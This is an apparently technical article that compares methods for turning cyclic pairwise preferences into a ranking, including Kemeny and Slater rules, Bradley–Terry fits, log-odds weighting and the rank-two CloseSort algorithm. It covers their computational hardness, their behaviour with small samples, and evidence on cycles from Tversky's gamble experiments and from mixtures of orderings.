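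For the invented agent, three orders tie at one reversal each. A, B, C reverses the 55% preference for C over A; C, A, B reverses the 80% preference for B over C; and B, C, A reverses the 90% preference for A over B. The last two reverse a strong preference and keep the weak one, but the rule does not favour A, B, C over them. A programmer who needed a single answer would have to add a tie-break, such as alphabetical order, which would then decide which preference the agent lost.

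Slater's rule is more natural when each pair meets only once. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) introduces it with a chess tournament in which everybody plays everybody and the organisers want a ranking with as few upsets as possible, an upset being a game that the lower-ranked player won. A single game gives no measure of strength, so the rule loses nothing by counting only who won. If an agent has made 20 choices on every pair, those choices do measure the strength of each preference, but Slater's rule discards that information.

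Adding options can break the tie in favor of the wrong order. Suppose we add an exact duplicate of C to the invented agent's options. The order A, B, C, C now reverses two preferences, one for each copy of C over A. The order C, C, A, B also reverses two. But B, C, C, A reverses only the preference for A over B, so it is the only best order, apart from swapping the copies. The rule reverses the agent's most reliable preference because it is the only one that both cycles share.

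Kemeny's rule needs more copies of C before this happens. With two copies, it keeps the ranking A, B, C, C, because reversing both preferences for C over A overrides a total margin of 2 + 2 = 4, while reversing the preference for A over B overrides a margin of 16. But enough weak preferences can outweigh a strong one. With nine copies, the margins for C over A add up to 18, so the rule reverses the agent's 90% preference for A over B to keep nine preferences of 55%.

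### Which order is most likely to be true?

Besides changing as little as possible, Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification, which begins with Condorcet. Suppose a true ranking exists and each answer about a pair is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, independently of the others. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) points out that such answers may be intransitive even though each is an attempt to report a consistent ranking. With three options and one answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p), or 16% if p is 0.8.

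Young works through Condorcet's own example, in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. If the true ranking is a, b, c, then 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 of the 180 answers are right and 80 are wrong. The probability of these votes is therefore proportional to

p^100 × (1 − p)^80.

Young calls the exponent of p the ranking's support. Because p is greater than one half, the ranking with the most support makes the votes most probable, whatever the exact value of p. The ranking b, c, a has the highest support of the six, 104, and reverses only the preference for a over b, which has the smallest majority. If p is 0.6, b, c, a makes the votes 1.5^4 (about five) times as probable as a, b, c does. The Borda order, b, a, c, has support of 94 and reverses both the preference for a over b and the preference for c over a.

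Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the most support, which is the number of answers that agree with the ranking. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) describes a version with a fixed number of answers on every pair, as in the invented agent's experiment. For this agent, the ranking A, B, C has a support of 43, and the runner-up, C, A, B, has 33. If p is 0.6, the first ranking makes the agent's choices about 58 times as probable as the second does.

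The most likely ranking need not begin with the option most likely to be best. Young showed that when answers are barely better than chance, the option with the highest Borda score is the better guess. Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 12 of 20 trials, B over C in 18, and C over A in 11. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which agrees with 39 of the 60 choices. The two rankings that begin with B agree with 37 and 35, but the other ranking that begins with A agrees with only 23. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and each choice matches the true ranking with probability p = 0.55, B has about a 50% chance of being the best option and A about 46%. If p is 0.6, A has about a 61% chance and B about 39%.

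This justification depends on the assumption of a single error rate, which fits the invented agent badly. If the agent's true ranking is A, B, C, it gave the right answer in 43 of 60 trials, or 72%. An agent that was right 72% of the time on every pair would choose A over C in about 14 of 20 trials. This agent chose A over C in only 9, but chose A over B in 18. People and machines usually make more mistakes when two options are close, and A and C are supposed to be the furthest apart. The Kemeny ranking still changes the fewest choices, but the agent's data give little reason to think that its one reversed preference came from random errors.

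### Weighting preferences by log-odds

When answers differ in reliability, the best weight for each is the log-odds that it is correct. In Young's example, a central bank committee votes on whether to raise interest rates. Two members have been right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. The committee is most likely to be right if it uses log-odds weights, which give each of the better forecasters about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) extends this to rankings and finds that a Kemeny rule with such weights is at least approximately optimal.

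In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) weight each pair of options rather than each respondent. They treat the choice probability for a pair as the probability that one option should precede the other, and they assume the pairs are independent. The likelihood of an order is then the product of the probabilities of its pairwise preferences.

For the invented agent, the order A, B, C has a likelihood of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.324, which is the chance that the agent would give the three answers matching that order if asked about each pair once. The next most likely order is C, A, B, at 0.099. The original cycle is more likely than any consistent order, at 0.396, but the calculation excludes cycles in advance and so selects A, B, C.

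Reversing a preference multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)/p, which lowers its logarithm by the log-odds of that preference. Finding the most likely order is therefore another weighted feedback arc set problem, with log-odds in place of margins. Liu and colleagues score an order by adding the log-odds of the preferences it keeps and subtracting the log-odds of those it reverses. They call this score J, and the order with the highest J is the most likely.

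Margins and log-odds are nearly proportional for weak preferences but diverge for strong ones. As a choice probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its margin as a share of trials rises from 0.80 to 0.98, while its log-odds more than double, from 2.2 to 4.6. The two weightings always give the same result in a three-option cycle, because the weakest preference has both the smallest margin and the smallest log-odds. They can give different results when cycles overlap and one strong preference is weighed against several others.

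### A four-option example

Liu and colleagues construct a case in which counting reversals gives a very different answer from weighing them. Their log-odds go as high as 25, which corresponds to choosing against a preference about once in 72 billion choices. The third column shows the more familiar probabilities that result from dividing every log-odds value by ten, which leaves both of the best orders unchanged.

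| Preference | Log-odds | Probability after dividing by ten | A, B, D, C | C, A, B, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 25 | 92% | reversed | kept |
| A over B | 15 | 82% | kept | kept |
| A over D | 8 | 69% | kept | kept |
| D over C | 6 | 65% | kept | reversed |
| B over C | 5 | 62% | kept | reversed |
| B over D | 2 | 55% | kept | kept |

The preference for C over A belongs to every cycle. One cycle runs from C to A to B and back to C, another from C to A to D and back to C, and a third from C to A to B to D and back to C. Reversing that one preference removes all three, so Slater's rule returns A, B, D, C, which agrees with five of the six preferences. Its score is

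J = 15 + 8 − 25 + 2 + 5 + 6 = 11.

The order C, A, B, D agrees with only four preferences, but the two it reverses are much weaker:

J = 25 − 5 − 6 + 15 + 8 + 2 = 39.

This is the highest possible score. Both orders keep the weakest preference, B over D, because reversing it would break only the longest cycle, which the other reversals break anyway. Whether a preference is kept depends on which cycles it belongs to as well as on its strength.

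The same example shows that margins and log-odds can give different rankings. At the original scale, every preference in a cycle except B over D is nearly certain, so its margin as a share of trials is close to 1. Reversing C over A overrides a margin of 1.00, while reversing the other two preferences overrides 0.99 + 1.00. Kemeny's rule with these margins therefore returns A, B, D, C, the same order as Slater's rule. When the log-odds are divided by ten, the margins fall to 0.85 for C over A and 0.24 + 0.29 for the other two, and the rule returns C, A, B, D. For an agent whose choices almost never vary, Kemeny's rule with margins comes close to counting reversals.

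Liu and colleagues find the best order with an algorithm they call CloseSort. It applies when each option can have a pair of numbers (x, y) such that the log-odds of i over j equal

x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

Mathematicians call a table of log-odds with this property rank two. Bradley–Terry scores are the special case in which every y is 1, since the formula then reduces to x(i) − x(j). With other values of y, the preferences can form cycles. The algorithm takes three steps:

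- Treat each pair of numbers as an arrow on a plane. In the example, A is (4, −3), B is (1, 3), C is (−3, −4) and D is (0, 2).
- Add the arrow that brings their sum back to zero. The four arrows add up to (2, −2), so the closing arrow is (−2, 2).
- Sort all five by direction, going anticlockwise, and read off the options that follow the closing arrow. It points at 135 degrees, C at 233, A at 323, B at 72 and D at 90, which gives C, A, B, D.

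The method works because the arrows, laid end to end, form a closed polygon, and J is twice its signed area. The edges enclose the most area when they turn steadily in one direction.

The polygon also shows that the second-best order, C, A, D, B, is close to the best. Its J is 35, which makes it about 82% as likely as the best order at the smaller scale. The two orders differ only in how they rank B and D, and the agent is nearly indifferent between those options.

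Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 sets of random arrows at each of several sizes and checked whether the order with the fewest reversals also maximised J. It did not in 14.7% of sets with four options, 35.5% with ten and 63.6% with 32. These figures probably overstate how often the choice between these two criteria matters for real preferences, because random arrows nearly always produce cycles when there are many options.

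Liu and colleagues also tested judgments by ten AI models, each comparing groups of seven similar AI systems on five questions. About 35% of these sets of judgments contained a cycle. Working from the same rank-two approximation, CloseSort beat the order with the fewest reversals by an average of only 0.1% of the total log-odds, even among the sets with cycles. It beat the Borda order by about 4%. Orders with similar values of J can still reverse different preferences, but on this evidence the weighting mattered less than avoiding the Borda order.

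### An order without strengths

A Kemeny ranking gives only the order of the options. For the invented agent, the ranking A, B, C omits the strengths of its preferences, which were 90% for A over B and 80% for B over C. It also places A above C without specifying how often the repaired agent should choose A over C.

Condorcet's noise model assigns the same strength to every preference. The best estimate of p for the invented agent is 72%, so the model predicts that the agent will choose A over B, B over C and A over C 72% of the time each. Kemeny's rule therefore preserves the direction of the two strong preferences but not their strength. The model's predictions weaken both, though less than the Bradley–Terry fit does.

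The rule can also return several tied rankings. If an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, there are three Kemeny rankings, and each reverses one of these preferences. None of them describes the agent well. Neither does a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives the three options equal scores, but it at least treats them alike.

Tied orders can disagree about everything they change. Peters uses a set of six options, which we can number 1 to 6. Each option beats every later one, except that 4 beats 1, 5 beats 2 and 6 beats 3. The set contains three cycles that share no preference, so any repair must reverse at least three preferences. Of the 720 possible orders, exactly two manage with three:

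- The order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 reverses the preferences for 4 over 1, 5 over 2 and 6 over 3.
- The order 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 reverses the preferences for 2 over 4, 3 over 4 and 3 over 5.

Each of the two repairs keeps every preference that the other removes. If all the preferences are equally strong, Kemeny's rule cannot choose between these orders either.

### How hard it is to find the order

Three options have six possible orders, few enough to check by hand. Ten have about 3.6 million, and 20 have more than two billion billion. Dynamic programming saves time by finding the best order for every subset of the options and building up from there, but the number of subsets still doubles with each new option. Liu and colleagues needed 0.44 seconds for 18 options with this method. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used to study language models have more than 10^150 subsets.

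No known method avoids this growth in every case. Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule are both NP-hard, so an algorithm for either whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of options would also quickly solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. A Bradley–Terry fit is far easier to compute, because it ranks options by their total wins when every pair has the same number of trials.

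Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy when there are one or two rankings to combine and NP-hard for every fixed number from three upwards. With two, either ranking is itself a best answer. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for four rankings or any larger even number. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues proved it for seven in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017), which left three and five open. Peters and Madarasi settled both cases in 2026 with separate proofs that the problem is NP-hard for three rankings. Hardness for three implies hardness for five because adding two exactly opposite rankings changes no margin.

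GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the construction behind Peters's proof, which Peters then simplified and checked in the proof language Lean. The construction uses many copies of the six-option set above. Each copy has two best orders, so it acts as a switch, and extra options link the switches so that the best overall order solves a known hard problem about dividing a network into two groups. Finding that order is hard because there are many separate cycles, each with more than one good repair, and the best repair for one cycle depends on how the others are repaired.

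If an agent switches at random between three consistent rankings, finding the single order that best summarises them can be hard, even though each ranking is simple. Madarasi shows that it remains hard when the rankings split two to one on every pair. All the margins are then equal, so Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule give the same results.

Several kinds of case are easier:

- **Large majorities.** If more than two thirds of the rankings agree on every pair, the majority preferences contain no cycle and give the Kemeny ranking directly. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a three-option cycle, so all three cannot have more than two thirds support. Madarasi proves that the problem is hard whenever the required support is two thirds or less. An agent that answers each pair separately has no such protection, and can have a cycle of 90% preferences.
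- **Few contradictions.** Karpinski and Schudy give an exact algorithm whose hardest part grows exponentially with the square root of the total weight the best order contradicts. It is fast for an agent that is already nearly consistent.
- **Special structure.** CloseSort takes little longer than sorting a list, if the log-odds are rank two and no comparisons are missing. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, give fast algorithms for another class, in which the cheapest repair always costs exactly as much as the largest number of cycles one can pack into the preferences without using any preference more often than its weight.

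Xia and Zheng prove, under a standard assumption about computation, that both rules remain hard to compute on average after small random changes to the hardest cases. They also find that Kemeny's rule is usually manageable to compute when the rankings are close to one another.

When the agent has compared every pair of options, a known algorithm can find an order whose total contradicted weight is within any chosen tolerance, such as 1%, of the minimum. For each tolerance, the running time grows as a power of the number of options. Even the Borda order contradicts at most five times as much total weight as the Kemeny ranking, a result that Karpinski and Schudy use as their starting point.

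An order with a nearly optimal cost may not be nearly the same repair as the optimal order. Karpinski and Schudy show that the number of pairs on which two orders differ is at most the sum of their costs, measured as shares of trials. For the invented agent, A, B, C costs 0.85 and C, A, B costs 1.35. The sum is 2.20, so the bound allows the orders to differ on two of the three pairs, and they do. The bound is useful when the agent is nearly consistent and both costs are small compared with the number of pairs.

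Madarasi proves that, with three input rankings, it is also computationally hard to check whether a proposed order is a Kemeny ranking, or to check whether it is the only one.

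## Which methods preserve weak preferences and which flatten them?

No method preserves weak preferences in every case. Kemeny rankings and minimum feedback arc sets never reverse a preference that is outside every cycle, however weak, but they record only its direction. Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian fits record strength, but they can reverse a weak preference even if it is outside every cycle. When many weak preferences conflict with one strong one, any of these methods can keep the weak ones and reverse the strong one.

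### Four cases compared

The table assumes that the agent faced every pair equally often. "Score fits" are the Bradley–Terry fit, the Thurstonian fit, and the log-odds projection, which is the least-squares fit to the log-odds. The last column shows whether the strength of the weak preference affects the result.

| Case | Method | Direction | Strength | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference outside every cycle | Score fits | usually kept, sometimes reversed | can rise or fall | moves the scores |
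| | Kemeny | always kept | not recorded | none |
| | Feedback arc set | always kept | not recorded | none |
| Weakest preference in a three-option cycle | Score fits | reversed | lost | pulls two scores together |
| | Kemeny | reversed | lost | none while it stays weakest |
| | Feedback arc set | depends on a tie-break | not recorded | none |
| Option that beats every other one weakly | Score fits | may miss first place | can rise or fall | moves the scores |
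| | Kemeny | always first | not recorded | none |
| | Feedback arc set | always first | not recorded | none |
| Many weak preferences against one strong one | Score fits | kept if there are enough of them | flattened | strengths add up |
| | Kemeny | kept if there are enough of them | not recorded | strengths add up |
| | Feedback arc set | kept if they close two or more cycles | not recorded | only their number counts |

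Kemeny's rule cannot reverse a preference that belongs to no cycle. If an order reversed such a preference, its other reversals would already break every cycle, and an order that made only those reversals would disagree less with the original preferences. The same argument applies to a minimum feedback arc set.

A score fit can strengthen a weak preference as well as weaken it. The consistent version of the invented agent chooses A over C 55% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry fit raises that figure to 76%. A score fit can also reverse a weak preference, as in Xing's example, where an option that narrowly beats both others drops to second place.

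With more options, the drop can be larger. Suppose an agent chooses A over each of B, C, D and E 55% of the time, and in any pair from those four chooses the earlier letter 90% of the time. A beats every other option, so none of the preferences for A can be part of a cycle, and Kemeny's rule ranks A first. But the Borda totals are 3.15 for B, 2.35 for C, 2.20 for A, 1.55 for D and 0.75 for E. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks A third and reverses two of the four preferences for A. It could not have ranked A last, because an option that wins more than half its trials against every other option has an above-average total.

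### Many weak preferences against one strong one

Suppose the agent chooses X over Y with log-odds of 3, or about 95% of the time. There are also k further options, which tie with one another. The agent chooses Y over each of them, and each of them over X, with log-odds of 1, or about 73% of the time. Each further option Z completes a cycle of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, so all k cycles share the preference for X over Y.

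Kemeny's rule with log-odds weights can break every cycle either by reversing X over Y, for a penalty of 3, or by reversing one weak preference in each cycle, for a total penalty of k. The rule therefore puts Y above X once k exceeds 3.

The log-odds projection has the same threshold. An option's score is the sum of its log-odds divided by the number of options, which is k + 2:

- X scores (3 − k)/(k + 2).
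- Y scores (k − 3)/(k + 2).
- Each further option scores (1 − 1)/(k + 2) = 0.

An unweighted feedback arc set compares one reversal with k, so it puts Y above X once k exceeds 1.

Using choice probabilities instead of log-odds lowers the threshold for Kemeny's rule. As shares of trials, the margins are 0.905 for X over Y and 0.462 for each weak preference. Two weak preferences add up to 0.924, so Y moves above X at k = 2. Y also moves above X at k = 2 in the Bradley–Terry fit, because X's Borda total is 0.953 + 0.269k and Y's is 0.047 + 0.731k.

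In the next table, each percentage is the fitted probability of choosing X over Y, and each letter is the higher-ranked option.

| k | Log-odds projection | Bradley–Terry fit | Kemeny, log-odds | Kemeny, shares | Feedback arc set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 65% | X | X | tie |
| 2 | 62% | 49.5% | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | tie | Y | Y |
| 4 | 42% | 35% | Y | Y | Y |
| 10 | 24% | 21% | Y | Y | Y |

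At k = 2, the Bradley–Terry fit represents the agent as almost indifferent between all four options. It cuts the 95% preference to just under 50% and the 73% preferences to just over 50%. With more options, the fit flattens the weak preferences less, and at k = 10 they are at 66%.

Below the threshold, Kemeny's rule reverses fewer weak preferences than the projection does. With two further options and log-odds weights, it reverses two of the four weak preferences, because it can put each further option either above X or below Y. The projection puts both options between X and Y, which reverses all four.

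Jiang and colleagues also study a version of the projection that minimises the sum of the absolute changes in log-odds instead of the sum of their squares. In this example, once k reaches 2, it keeps every weak preference at 73% and changes only the strong preference, from 95% for X to 88% for Y. This result does not depend on how strong the preference for X was.

Kemeny's rule with choice shares has a similar limit. A margin can't exceed 1, so three further options would outweigh the preference for X over Y even if the agent had never chosen Y. With log-odds weights, the number of options needed grows in proportion to the log-odds of X over Y.

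Weak preferences can therefore prevail if there are enough of them. As with the duplicates of C, the methods count ten wordings of one outcome as ten separate reasons to rank Y above X.

### What small samples change

So far the choice probabilities have been treated as known. In practice, an experimenter estimates them from a limited number of trials, and weak preferences are the easiest to get wrong. If an agent's true probability of choosing A over C is 55%, the agent will choose C more often than A in about 25% of 20-trial experiments, and will choose them equally often in about 16%. Kemeny's rule treats the observed majorities as the agent's true preferences, so it can preserve a preference that the agent doesn't have.

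A Bradley–Terry fit reduces this problem by combining evidence from different pairs. With n options of nearly equal score and m trials per pair, the gap between two fitted scores has a sampling variance of about 8/(nm), compared with about 4/m for the log-odds estimated from the direct trials alone. With 14 options, the fit is as precise as an estimate from seven times as many direct trials. For the 55% preference and 20 trials per pair, the chance of getting the direction wrong falls from about 33% (counting a tie as half an error) to about 12%.

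This gain depends on the Bradley–Terry model being true. If the model is false, more trials make the estimate more precise but do not remove the distortion that Okahara and colleagues describe.

A rank-two model, which gives each option two numbers instead of one, can combine evidence across pairs and still represent cycles. Liu and colleagues tested this on 5,120 simulated sets of preferences over 14 options, nearly all of which contained cycles. They drew 4, 16 or 64 observations for each of the 91 pairs and used exact search to find the best order for the observed log-odds. They also found the best order for the closest rank-two approximation to those log-odds, then scored both orders against the true log-odds.

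The rank-two order did better than the exact method's order in 68.6% of cases with 4 observations per pair, 84.7% with 16 and 85.7% with 64. Its average shortfall from the best possible order was 18% smaller than the exact method's with 4 observations and 60% smaller with 64. The exact method found the best order for the data, but it also fitted the data's sampling errors.

Going from 4 to 64 observations cut the Borda order's average shortfall by only 27%, compared with 94% for the rank-two order. Most of the Borda order's shortfall arose because the Borda method targets a different order, which no amount of data would correct.

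These simulations favour the rank-two method because the true preferences were rank two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its performance on other preferences depends on how much of those preferences' structure two numbers per option can capture. In their data from AI judges, the method's advantage came mostly from the sets of judgments that contained cycles. Where the majorities were consistent, ranking systems by how many others they beat agreed better with the observed log-odds than the rank-two method did.

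Another response to scarce data is to treat some weak preferences as indifference. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) replaces the fixed S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model with one estimated from the choices. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, which can have any shape as long as it never falls as the score gap grows. Where the observed probabilities fall, the method merges neighbouring gaps and gives them their average probability. If choices between options with similar scores don't consistently favour the higher-scoring one, the curve is flat at exactly one half and the model returns a tie.

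For the invented agent, the first pass of this method starts from the Bradley–Terry scores. In order of increasing score gap, the observed probabilities are 80% for B over C, 90% for A over B and 45% for A over C. The last should be at least as high as the others, so the method averages it with the 90%, giving 67.5%. That is below 80%, so the method averages all three, giving 72% for every pair. This keeps more of the two strong preferences than the Bradley–Terry fit's 65% and 55%, but no longer distinguishes between them.

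### When each method finds a true order

If an agent has a true preference order and its choices are noisy reports of it, a good method should find that order given enough trials. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, compare several methods by this standard. They prove that the log-odds projection and the spectral method converge on an optimal ranking if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Borda counting and the Bradley–Terry maximum-likelihood fit converge on one under a strictly more general condition.

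When every pair has the same number of trials, a Bradley–Terry fit returns the Borda order, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. The fit therefore agrees with every majority as long as the winner of each pair also has the higher Borda total. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this, apart from ties, but weak stochastic transitivity doesn't, as the example with A in third place shows.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, make no assumptions about the choice probabilities and ask how many trials it takes to recover the Borda order. With n options and r trials per pair, counting wins recovers the whole order with a probability of at least 1 − 1/n¹³ if neighbouring options' average choice probabilities differ by at least

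8 × √(log n / (n × r)).

Halving the smallest gap therefore quadruples the number of trials needed. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee is for the Borda order, though, so in the five-option example more trials would only make it more certain that A came third.

The corresponding guarantees for Kemeny's rule and minimum feedback arc sets don't require strong stochastic transitivity. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assume that the agent answers each pair once, with independent errors, and is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ for some fixed γ above zero. They prove that an order with the fewest contradictions is then very likely to place the average option within a constant number of positions of its true rank, and the worst within a constant multiple of log n, where n is the number of options. The exact order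 can't be recovered when there are many options, because only one noisy answer directly compares any two neighbours. If the experimenter can repeat questions, asking each one a number of times proportional to log n is enough to recover the exact order.

They also show that a polynomial-time algorithm can usually find the best order under these assumptions, even though the general problem is NP-hard. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) extends the approach to agents that give several complete but noisy rankings. The most likely order is again close to the true one, and the paper's algorithm runs faster with more rankings.

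Assuming a fixed γ rules out preferences arbitrarily close to indifference, and the guarantees become much looser as γ shrinks. The 2007 bound on the worst displacement is proportional to 1/γ⁴. If answers are right 55% of the time instead of 90%, γ falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and the bound becomes 4,096 times as large.

Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, work out the best achievable accuracy when the agent answers N questions about randomly chosen pairs. Up to a constant factor, and until the order is no better than a guess, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is

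n³ / (N × γ²).

At γ = 0.05, an experimenter therefore needs about 64 times as many answers as at γ = 0.40 to reach the same accuracy.

Mao and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that comes close to this limit if every answer is equally reliable. It first ranks the options by their wins. For options with very different totals, it then replaces the observed results with a pooled estimate of the common choice probability. It keeps the observed results for options with similar totals, counts the wins again and repeats the process.

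### Choosing a method

The choice of method matters least for options that are far apart in the ranking. Jiang and colleagues observe that when most of the inconsistency is confined to triangles, the order of the 4th, 60th and 100th options can be reliable even though the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th is not. In their example, diners disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and also caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

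A Bradley–Terry fit is better when trials are scarce, the strength of preferences matters, and log-odds roughly add along chains, so that the log-odds of choosing A over C are close to those of A over B plus those of B over C. Makur and Singh's test of whether the model holds can detect departures of about 1/√(nm), with n options and m trials per pair. When m is small, departures of about that size can already make the spectral and Borda orders disagree, so passing the test does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

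The log-odds projection is more suitable when the agent has faced some pairs far more often than others and no scores fit its choices exactly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses it to define scores for language models when the Bradley–Terry model fails. The projection weights every pair equally, so testing one pair more often doesn't change what the scores are meant to measure. The method needs enough trials to estimate each pair's log-odds, which are infinite if one option wins every time.

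Kemeny's rule is preferable when there are many trials per pair and the direction of each preference matters more than its strength. It also suits someone who wants an option that narrowly beats every other to stay first. Log-odds weights better protect a highly reliable preference that conflicts with several weak ones. If cycles seem real but each pair has few trials, a rank-two model may give a better order than exact optimisation on the raw counts. An unweighted feedback arc set makes most sense when there is only one answer per pair.

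Young argued that someone who only needs to identify the best option can use the Borda score when judgments are barely better than chance. When voters' judgments are almost always right, the option most likely to be best is one that comes first in a Kemeny ranking, according to Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*.

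## Can a fit tell a weak preference from noise, indifference or mixed orderings?

Usually it can't, if all it has are counts of choices. The invented agent chose C over A in 11 of 20 trials, and at least six kinds of agent could have produced that count:

- an agent that slightly prefers C
- an agent that is indifferent and in effect tosses a coin
- an agent whose opinion of C swings widely from one trial to the next
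- an agent with several firm rankings, about half of which favour C
- an agent that picks whichever option comes first on the screen
- an agent for which A is much better, but which rarely notices why

In a Bradley–Terry fit, a near-even count is evidence that two options have similar utilities, whether the count comes from a weak preference, noise, indifference or mixed orderings. Other data, such as answers given close together or with the options in a different order, can distinguish some of these cases.

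### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce preference cycles in people by exploiting a shortcut they might take. Under this threshold rule, choosers first compare two options on the attribute that matters most, and decide by it if the difference exceeds some threshold. Otherwise they ignore the difference and decide by a second attribute.

Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but disregards gaps of 3 IQ points or less, because the tests are unreliable. Applicant X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 123 and four years, and Z has 126 and two years. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, and Z over X for intelligence. Each choice is firm and has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle.

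Tversky tested the rule with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance when they were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed this pattern in a preliminary session. These eight then chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Six had majority cycles, all in the predicted direction. Tversky's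 statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them.

Participant 1 chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%. None of these preferences is weak, but the participant's Borda totals for the five gambles all lie between 1.85 and 2.15 out of a possible 4, so a Bradley–Terry fit would give the gambles nearly equal scores. The strongest preference in the fit would be b over c, at about 56%.

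Other evidence suggests that people used the threshold rule. One participant described it almost exactly in an interview afterwards. Tversky also gave 36 new students three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 showed the cyclic pattern, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, which would have pushed more of them over people's thresholds. In a second experiment, he estimated thresholds for 15 students choosing between college applicants and built new applicant profiles around them. Of the sets of three applicants, 30.7% produced cyclic choices. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and weak stochastic transitivity allowed for 19.9%.

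### Mixtures of consistent orderings

Someone who switches between consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who meets a student three times a week, each time at whichever of two places is nearer to her classroom that day. On Mondays the order from nearest to farthest is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle.

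A mixture of orderings can't produce every cycle, though. Each ordering agrees with at most two of a cycle's three preferences, so in any mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues write this limit in another form, as a "triangle inequality". The professor's probabilities add up to exactly 2. The invented agent's add up to 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.55 = 2.25, so no mixture of orderings can produce them. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, C can beat A at most 30% of the time in a mixture.

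The agent could still be drawing from a mixture of orderings if luck pushed the counts over the limit. The mixture that makes its choices most probable has probabilities of 84%, 71% and 44%, and would produce an excess this large by chance about 7% of the time. With the same shares of choices in 40 trials per pair, this would happen about 2% of the time.

For up to five options, some mixture of orderings fits if and only if every set of three options satisfies the triangle inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants. Six violated the inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could plausibly explain. An ordering agrees with at most four of the five steps in Participant 1's cycle, so a mixture's probabilities for those steps can't total more than 4. The observed shares total 4.10, just over that limit.

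The evidence for majority cycles was also weaker than Tversky thought. His test used a standard chi-square distribution, which is wrong when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the test with the right distribution, and only one participant's violation remained significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 again supported Tversky, but none of the models it compared were mixtures of orderings.

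Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair, across three sets: Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, gambles with equal expected values, and gambles with prizes such as film rentals. Only one student broke the limits significantly, in two of the three sets. The test had a reasonable chance of finding violations, because it detected 76.6% of 1,000 random alternatives to the mixture model. Animals may be different, since four of 12 gray jays in an earlier study broke the limits significantly.

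Counting cycles would have been misleading. The researchers divided each student's answers into 20 rounds of one answer per pair and counted the cyclic triples of gambles. One student had 55 out of 200, about as many as coin tosses would produce, yet a mixture of orderings still fitted. The student who broke the limits had only 29 in one of the two sets. Indifference alone can create cycles. If an agent tosses a coin for every choice between three options, its majority choices will form a cycle in about 14% of experiments with 20 trials per pair.

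*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, using 15 choices per pair. It reports that their preferences were unstable but transitive.

But the test can also miss a real cyclic preference. Suppose one person always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option by mistake in a third of trials. Suppose another draws one of the professor's three rankings afresh for every question. Like the professor, both choose A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two thirds, so no number of trials could tell them apart. Regenwetter and colleagues object, however, that theories based on mistakes tend to need implausibly high error rates.

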